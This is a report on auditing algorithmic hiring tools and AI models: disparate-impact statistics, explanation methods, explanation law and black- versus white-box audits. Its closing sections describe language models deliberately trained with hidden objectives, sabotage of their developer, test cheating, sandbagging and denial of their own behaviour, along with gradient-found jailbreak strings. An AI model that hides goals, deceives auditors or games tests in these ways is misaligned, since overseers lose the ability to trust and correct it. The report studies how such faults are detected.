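Bommasani and colleagues then obtained records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled the data, they got the same reassuring result as the company. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

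US guidance, however, applies the test to each job separately. The researchers tested 772 positions this way for adverse impact against Black applicants, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. In 136 positions, the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Some of these could be false alarms, because across 772 tests some results are likely to meet these thresholds by chance. So the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence so that no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. That left 82 positions, or 10.62% of those tested.

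The same analysis found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, against Hispanic applicants in 0.80% and against white applicants in 0.46%. If Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group selected most often, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

The 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The share of people is higher than the share of applications because some people applied to several jobs, only one of which was among the 82. Stanford HAI's page incorrectly states that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, when that figure is the share of applications.

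Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. Among Black applicants to sales jobs, for example, the overall impact ratio was 0.94, but two of the 64 positions tested still showed adverse impact after the correction. The choice of grouping matters for regulation because the official sample calculation for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to merge all of a vendor's data.

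The 2020 audit and the 2026 study can both be right. The audit showed that models passed a test on a balanced group from the company's database, while the study showed what happened to the people who applied for each job. Those applicants may have played the games differently from the test group. This is only a possible explanation, since Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, but it shows why an auditor should repeat a pre-deployment test on real applicants.

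### The data agreement and the missing answers

Bommasani and colleagues could do this study only because pymetrics agreed to share its records, and they printed the agreement in their paper. The company could not veto or edit the findings. It had 30 days to review a draft and could demand only the removal of confidential company information. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems during those 30 days and have the paper mention its efforts. It could also delay publication by up to another 30 days to file patents.

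These terms protected the researchers' conclusions but limited what anyone else can do with the data. The researchers could not pass the records on without permission, and they had to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, though either side could have ended the arrangement with 30 days' notice. Other researchers would need a new agreement to check the figure of 10.62%.

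The largest gap in the data is race. Only 40.2% of applicants reported it, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. (In 2020 the company had told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey.) Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing answers and had no names to guess from. They expect their results to understate the problem, because they left out many affected applicants and could not test positions where too few people reported their race. This is a good reason to think their count of affected people is too low, but the impact ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who did not report their race scored differently from those who did.

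The researchers list other limits. They studied one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads CVs. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or whether the models picked good employees. They also did not know what employers did with the recommendations. However, each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at people the software had rejected. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. The employer may argue that the test serves a business need, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served that need equally well.

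### Rejection by many employers

People who apply to several companies that share a vendor may not get several independent chances. In the pymetrics data, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two positions served by the same model would get the same score twice. Even when the models differed, they used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

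Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from any of them. As a rough guide, if each position rejected 42% of applicants, the average in this data, and the rejections were independent, about 3% of applicants would be rejected from all four (0.42⁴). The researchers calculated their baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people rejected from every position they applied to was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but this figure is based on only 522 people.

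The excess does not by itself show that the shared vendor was at fault. Some applicants may be weaker in ways that any employer would notice, and every employer would reject them more often. The researchers compared their results with a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which every company rejected the same applicant matched the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for all the companies to reject. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary differences between applicants.

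A simulation shows how much applicants could gain by applying more widely. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited each person to jobs related to those they had actually applied for, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

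Language models from different companies may reject the same job candidates. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of candidates rejected by all the models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. After post-training, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because the models had become less likely to choose older candidates. Post-training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs, which is one reason they agreed more. An auditor who examined only one of these models could measure its age bias but would not see how many candidates all ten rejected.

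### What outputs leave open

Both methods can show that a system treats groups differently without showing why. The pymetrics games did not ask about race, so something in the way people played must have been related to it. The selection rates do not identify which game or trait was responsible. Paired tests get closer to a cause because the auditor controls what changes, but the auditor can easily change two things by accident. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran saw an apparent penalty of 0.32 points against Black names after they reworded the instructions. It shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for the different applications the two groups had been given.

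Testing can also miss rare failures. If a system mishandles one CV in 1,000, an auditor who tests 3,000 randomly chosen CVs has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure. If it mishandles one in 10,000, the chance is about 74%. The fault that misread the logistics applicant's dates might depend on an unusual file layout that no test CV has. Researchers disagree about whether an audit without access to the system's internals can be enough, partly because of faults like this.

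A system may also behave differently in a context that nobody tested. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran simple paired tests, in which several leading models of the time showed very little bias when told to avoid it. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models consistently favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. A vendor could truthfully report little bias on the simple tests while its customers used the model in conditions that produced these gaps.

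Finally, selection rates do not explain individual decisions. In the finance example, equal rates would have meant 100 more recommendations for Black applicants, but an auditor cannot tell from the figures which of the 300 rejected people should have received them.

Replaying a single case with a changed input can also leave the reason for a decision unclear. The rejected logistics applicant passes with a score of 0.52 when the auditor removes the ten-month gap, but also scores 0.52 when the gap stays and the CV lists one more of the skills. Either change would have reversed the decision, so the test alone cannot show whether the applicant was rejected for the gap or for the missing skill.

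## Explaining the scores of statistical models

When more than one fact about an applicant could have reversed a decision, an auditor needs a rule for dividing the result among them. Feature attribution provides one by splitting a model's score among its input features. The best-known version is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for sharing winnings among players who cooperate in a game.

### Shapley values

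Suppose a hiring model looks at only two things, a degree and relevant experience. It gives a score of 0.3 to an applicant with neither, 0.5 to one with only the degree, 0.4 to one with only the experience, and 0.9 to one with both. To explain a score of 0.9, the calculation starts from 0.3 and adds the two facts one at a time, in each possible order:

| Order | Degree adds | Experience adds |
|---|---|---|
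| Degree first | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Experience first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. The degree alone adds 0.2 and the experience alone adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when an applicant has both, and the method splits it equally between the two.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the general formula for the value of feature i in a model with d features:

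φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so a model with 20 features has 524,288 sets for each feature. SHAP, the standard software, therefore usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the sets. The model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP replaces those outside S with values from other people in a background dataset and averages the resulting scores.

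### What the values mean

The degree's value of 0.35 is its share of the 0.6 by which this applicant outscored someone with neither qualification. Without the degree, the applicant's score would fall by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, so the value does not predict the effect of removing the degree. It also does not show that graduates do the job better, since the model may have learned to copy recruiters who preferred them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that attributions describe causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold.

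The values also depend on the baseline, which is the person or group that the calculation compares the applicant with. In the logistics company's formula, each feature's contribution to z is its weight times the difference from the baseline. The rejected applicant has four years' experience, three skills and a recorded ten-month gap, for a z of −0.4. Here is the same rejection measured against two invented applicants:

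| Baseline | Years | Skills | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant: 8 years, 3 skills, no gap (z = 1.7) | −1.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Borderline applicant: 3 years, 4 skills, 4-month gap (z = 0) | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The main reason for an applicant's low score may be a lack of experience when the baseline is a strong applicant, but a missing skill when the baseline is a borderline applicant with even less experience. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor learns very little from an attribution without a stated baseline.

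*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) favours explaining a rejection by comparing the applicant with a baseline close to the cut-off, because this shows the applicant which standard they missed. It discusses a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that allows such a baseline, although the researchers' own illustration used a much stronger profile. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each declined borrower with up to 50 people who narrowly passed.

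### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME, another popular method, explains a complex model by fitting a simple one that approximates it near a single case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. For the logistics applicant, LIME would report that an extra skill adds about 0.12 to the score, an extra year adds about 0.10, and each month of gap subtracts about 0.01. These figures apply only to similar cases, and for someone who already scores 0.95, an extra skill adds only about 0.02.

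*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out two weaknesses in LIME. LIME draws its copies at random, so its explanation can vary between runs. It also changes each feature independently, which can produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years' experience. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats cases that will never occur.

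A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to give people useful reasons without opening the model. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. One decision usually has many counterfactuals. The logistics applicant would have passed with any of these changes:

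- a gap of one month instead of ten
- one more of the listed skills
- five and a half years' experience instead of four
- six more months' experience and a gap five months shorter

Each statement is true, but if the rejection letter mentioned only the missing skill, the applicant would never learn that the software had wrongly recorded a gap. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several different counterfactuals, which would help. Listing the facts the software used would help more, because the applicant could then check them.

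### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to the same models. The models used data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The researchers compared the explanations using measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and negative when they tend to be opposite.

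For a neural network that rated defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated results for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a correlation of 0.90. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they often ran into disagreements between methods. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

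Explanation methods still disagree in recent work on credit. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features for the same loan model, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. A lender who gives borrowers only the top few reasons could therefore give different reasons depending on the method used.

Some disagreement between the methods is reasonable because they measure different things. SHAP divides up a score's distance from a baseline, while LIME estimates the effect of small changes. Sarpong and Commey therefore think it is usually pointless to ask which of two methods is correct before deciding what the explanation is for.

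This defence does not apply when the same method gives different explanations for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the same models and cases, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. One run attributed the refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history. For one type of neural network, the leading feature differed between two runs 43% of the time on a large consumer credit dataset. Results were much steadier on two small datasets, where the usual leading feature came first in 96–97% of runs.

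An auditor can reduce this noise by using a larger background sample, though this takes more computing time. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the ranking changes. Summarizing the background data made the runs more consistent, but the results often differed from those for the full dataset.

It would help auditors to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision, or merely plausible. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the named features are enough to produce the score, while another measures how far the score falls without them. A company can also make explanations that hide a factor the model relies on, so an external auditor should generate its own explanations instead of accepting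 the company's.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A human reviewer is supposed to notice when a model is wrong, and an explanation should make that easier. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and explanations did not change this.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed those studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations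 better, though the uncertainty range includes no benefit. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. If feedback explains the difference, hiring is a difficult case, because recruiters rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done.

Haag (2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, found a more favourable result. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help, but that comparison cannot separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains.

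Explanations can make people less likely to notice a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The researchers showed 83 people eight of its predictions with different amounts of accurate but unhelpful information, such as the model's overall accuracy and charts of the candidate's grades. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule, and people who saw the most information went along with 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3% for the others.

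Information about the bias itself has had better results. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. But the improvement over plain recommendations was marginal, and the researchers simulated both the recommendations and the bias figures. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explained a loan model biased against women, and found that trust fell as comprehension rose. A company that judges its explanations by how much users trust the system could therefore choose the least informative ones.

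Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on spotting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. Most of this research tests people who see a case briefly. An auditor who can rerun the model and change its inputs has a better chance of finding an error, so these results apply more to what the recruiter sees on screen than to the auditor's tools.

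### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models that people can read directly in high-stakes uses, such as short lists of rules or scorecards with a few whole-number points, instead of trying to explain complex models. Her main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that always matched the complex model could replace it. An auditor who relies on an imperfect explanation has to check both the explanation and the model.

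Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. One example was a list of three rules that used only age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool used in US courts. A readable model would also have helped the participants in Correll and colleagues' experiment, who could not discover the bar exam rule from accuracy figures and charts. Anyone could have seen the discrimination if the rule had been on the screen.

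The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note about deep neural networks. Accuracy matters in high-stakes decisions too, because a less accurate medical model misses more illnesses. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or months out of work, and harder to make for text and images, where a single word or pixel means little on its own. Researchers have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but no software that employers could check line by line is comparable to a large language model at reading whole CVs.

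Research from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened Rudin's criticism of separate explanations but done less to settle the dispute about accuracy. SHAP's unstable rankings and the trust that irrelevant charts produced are reasons to prefer a readable model. Shanklin and colleagues report that lenders have nevertheless been moving from simple scorecards to more complex models. An organisation can settle the accuracy question for a particular dataset by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors on new cases. If the readable model does as well, the organisation has little reason to use the other.

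People can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is readable. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors. The logistics company's formula is about as readable as a model can be, and it still rejected the applicant over a misread date. But the formula shows exactly how much the ten-month gap lowered the applicant's score, so an auditor knows where to look.

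### What the law accepts as an explanation

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Shanklin and colleagues explain that a lender must list the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the federal regulator withdrew guidance that explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

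A lender could use Shapley values to pick the reasons for a notice, but the top-ranked reasons can omit what matters most to the borrower. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice would not prompt the borrower to check it.

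European Union law goes further, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the case that led to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation under the GDPR, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

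An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but what the company had to provide remained in dispute. A court-appointed expert proposed that it disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let CK check the company's answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over the year around her assessment. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure, and what happens if the information is a trade secret.

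Legal scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because only a non-binding recital mentions one explicitly. In February 2025 the Court held that the GDPR does contain this right. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not understand them. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complex.

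The Court added that telling someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not specify how many a company must give or how to choose them. The logistics company could not cite only the missing skill, because the applicant must also be able to understand which data the software used. Another part of the same right lets people obtain their data and check that it is correct, which would reveal the false gap.

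The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The recruiter at the logistics company never opened the rejected CV, so the applicant has a good argument that the decision qualifies. The EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court can therefore see the formula even when the applicant cannot, and can check whether the company's explanation matches it.

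## Access to a model's internals and its developer's documents

A court could easily check the logistics company's explanation against its four-number formula, but with a language model it would have to work from billions of unlabelled numbers. Auditors disagree about how much they can learn from access to a model's internals, and several experiments in 2026 tried to measure this.

Most outside auditors don't have access to a model's internals or its developer's documents. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a model's owner can typically inspect everything, a company that uses the model has its own logs and instructions, and an outside regulator can see only inputs and outputs unless the owner cooperates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making developers more secretive.

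### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system have to guess which inputs matter. Their queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, and a developer who knows the test questions in advance can train the model to pass the test without fixing the flaw. These auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so if a chatbot declines a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer.

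An auditor who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each number of the input would affect the output. Software can use the gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail, which is much faster than trying inputs one at a time. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but approximations work. They often produce strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. In hiring, such a search might find a string that gets any CV past the cut-off. Auditors who can only query a model can still use attacks found on other models whose weights are public. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on such models.

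Activations can show what information a model has available. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor with only black-box access can compare the chatbot's answers only for the questions they try. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

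Retraining a model can uncover abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. For example, developers train models not to help with crimes, but further training on a small number of examples can undo this. An auditor who retrains a copy can find out how easily someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to retrain it, could do the same.

Documents and data help an auditor trace a problem to its source. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and sexually abusive material that others had overlooked. Internal test results show which risks the developer has not tested for, and design records show whether it knew about a flaw. The logistics company's records might show that its model learned from past recruiters' choices.

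### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, answered the paper in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. Her company collects all the historical data it can get, either from the company that uses the algorithm or through a regulator. It then examines how the system treated real people, rather than guessing which inputs to try.

O'Neil agrees that black-box audits do not show which component failed or how to repair it, but thinks an audit should only establish whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating Black patients badly. Finding the cause is an engineer's job, and an auditor who is also paid to make repairs has an incentive to find problems. O'Neil does not care what a system's reasoning looks like as long as it consistently passes a set of discrimination tests, and considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

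Part of this disagreement is about terms. An auditor with a company's records of its past decisions has more than what Casper and colleagues call black-box access, and the records can be more useful than the code. At pymetrics, the adverse impact was found in the records of real applicants, not in the source code.

The two sides also focus on different systems. O'Neil's method suits checking whether software that has already made many similar decisions is harming some group. Casper and colleagues focus largely on general-purpose models, some of them unreleased, and on the worst that a model might do. An unreleased model has no past decisions to study, and a rare, severe failure may not appear in the records of a released one.

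They still disagree about a system that passes every outcome test for bad reasons. O'Neil would let it pass and keep monitoring it. Casper and colleagues would want to know the reasons, because bad ones could start to cause harm when the applicants or the job change.

### How to inspect a language model

As a language model reads a CV, it computes a row of thousands of activations for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on these rows. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can infer applicants' sex from CVs without names. The auditor runs 2,000 CVs from known men and women through the model, saves the activations h from one layer, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that p is close to 1 for women and 0 for men:

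p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The auditor then tests the probe on new CVs. If it identifies the applicant's sex correctly 90% of the time, the activations contain information about sex, but the model may not use that information in its score. If the probe does no better than chance, a different kind of probe, or one at another layer, might still succeed.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes using probes to check whether a model can distinguish a test from real use. If a probe showed that it can, that would be a warning sign even if the model had behaved well so far, because the model would have the information it needs to behave differently outside tests.

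An auditor has to know what to look for before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each row of activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, can help find candidates. Researchers label each item, called a feature, by looking at the texts in which it is active. If a feature labelled "ethnicity" is active while a medical model chooses a dose, the auditor has good reason to test whether ethnicity changes the dose. The feature alone does not prove that it does, because the label may be wrong or the feature may have no effect on the dose. In *AxBench*, a benchmark that used two small models, sparse autoencoders detected concepts less well than simpler methods.

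Steering tests cause and effect by changing the activations. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used it to look for bias in simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. To test for gender bias, they first find a direction v in the activations that corresponds to gender, using texts with more or less gendered language. They remove explicit mentions of gender from the test case and change its activations h as follows:

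h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already points in that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ makes the activations neutral on gender. The auditor then sets λ anywhere from −1 to 1 to push them towards male or female. Suppose h has only two activations, (0.7, 1.5), and v is (1, 0). The neutral version is (0, 1.5), and the two extremes are (−1, 1.5) and (1, 1.5). Everything else stays the same, so if the model's credit rating changes between the extremes, this direction affects the rating.

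Cyberey and colleagues found that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, even where standard black-box tests showed little or no bias. This does not prove that the models would treat real men and women differently, because the direction might carry other information or the push might be unrealistically large. The researchers scaled the push to the range the model shows on ordinary text, and report that it had little effect on other relevant variables. They also confirmed the bias with a different black-box test. A well-designed black-box test can therefore find at least some of this bias, although an auditor might not think to run it without the steering result.

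### AuditBench

To compare auditing methods, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they plant the faults themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models.

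Each model was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%, according to the team's summary. The team then trained all of them to deny the behaviour, using a milder and a tougher method.

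The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
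| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User-message generation with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| These three tools without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of text outside any conversation. In user-message generation, it writes what a user might say. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and without it these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

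The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from partway through the model into words, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in sentences. With the milder denial training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. With the tougher denial training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. No tool, black-box or white-box, added more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the tougher denial training.

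The investigator got these results partly because it used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

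In other cases, white-box tools helped a great deal. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools with a helper did slightly better, with 15 each.

These results support O'Neil's view that auditors can learn a lot from outputs, but they do not show that ordinary customer access is enough. The chat-only investigator had roughly the access that most developers' services offer. The best black-box tools require more than that, because they need control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate speakers. Better white-box tools could also change the ranking. The Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes research on the inner workings of models, describes a newer method of translating activations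 into text, and agents that used it outperformed baselines on an auditing benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench does not measure false accusations, since every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made the test easier.

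### Planted bias in medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace ran a similar experiment on a high-stakes decision in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026). They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. They kept 163 models that reliably showed the bias, 61 for race, 59 for gender and 43 for age.

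The auditor was an AI agent that knew only that the model answered medical questions and might be biased. It saw ten sample answers and could then ask up to 15 questions, including medical cases it made up. The researchers chose the samples so that the biased answers were not wrong more often than the others, because a higher error rate would have revealed the bias. Another model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 on how well it described the planted bias.

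The auditor described the race bias best and the age bias worst. Much of the difference comes from the models' written reasoning. When a model with the race bias chose the biased answer, its reasoning openly relied on race 79% of the time, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Across the models, black-box audit scores correlated closely with how often the reasoning revealed the bias.

White-box tools helped most with the bias that was already easiest to detect. All three tools that Wang and colleagues tested raised scores for the race bias, but steering towards honesty lowered scores for the age bias by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor then suspected a bias involving bipolar disorder and never tested the patient's age, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. In another case, a tool that translates activations into words showed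 "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage" and "minimal". The auditor then identified the underdosing, which it had missed with black-box access, and its score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

With black-box access, the auditor used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, so an auditor that used more turns might have found more of the age bias. The study also does not show how often the auditor would flag an unbiased model as biased, because all 163 models were biased.

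### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than the unintended faults auditors look for. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than one that developed gradually. If so, white-box tools may do even worse on unintended faults than they did in AuditBench.

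Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that affect the audit. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models were worse at ordinary conversation than the original model, and a classifier could easily distinguish their reasoning from the original's. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler training method, the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. The pattern was inconsistent in their medical models. Race-biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less.

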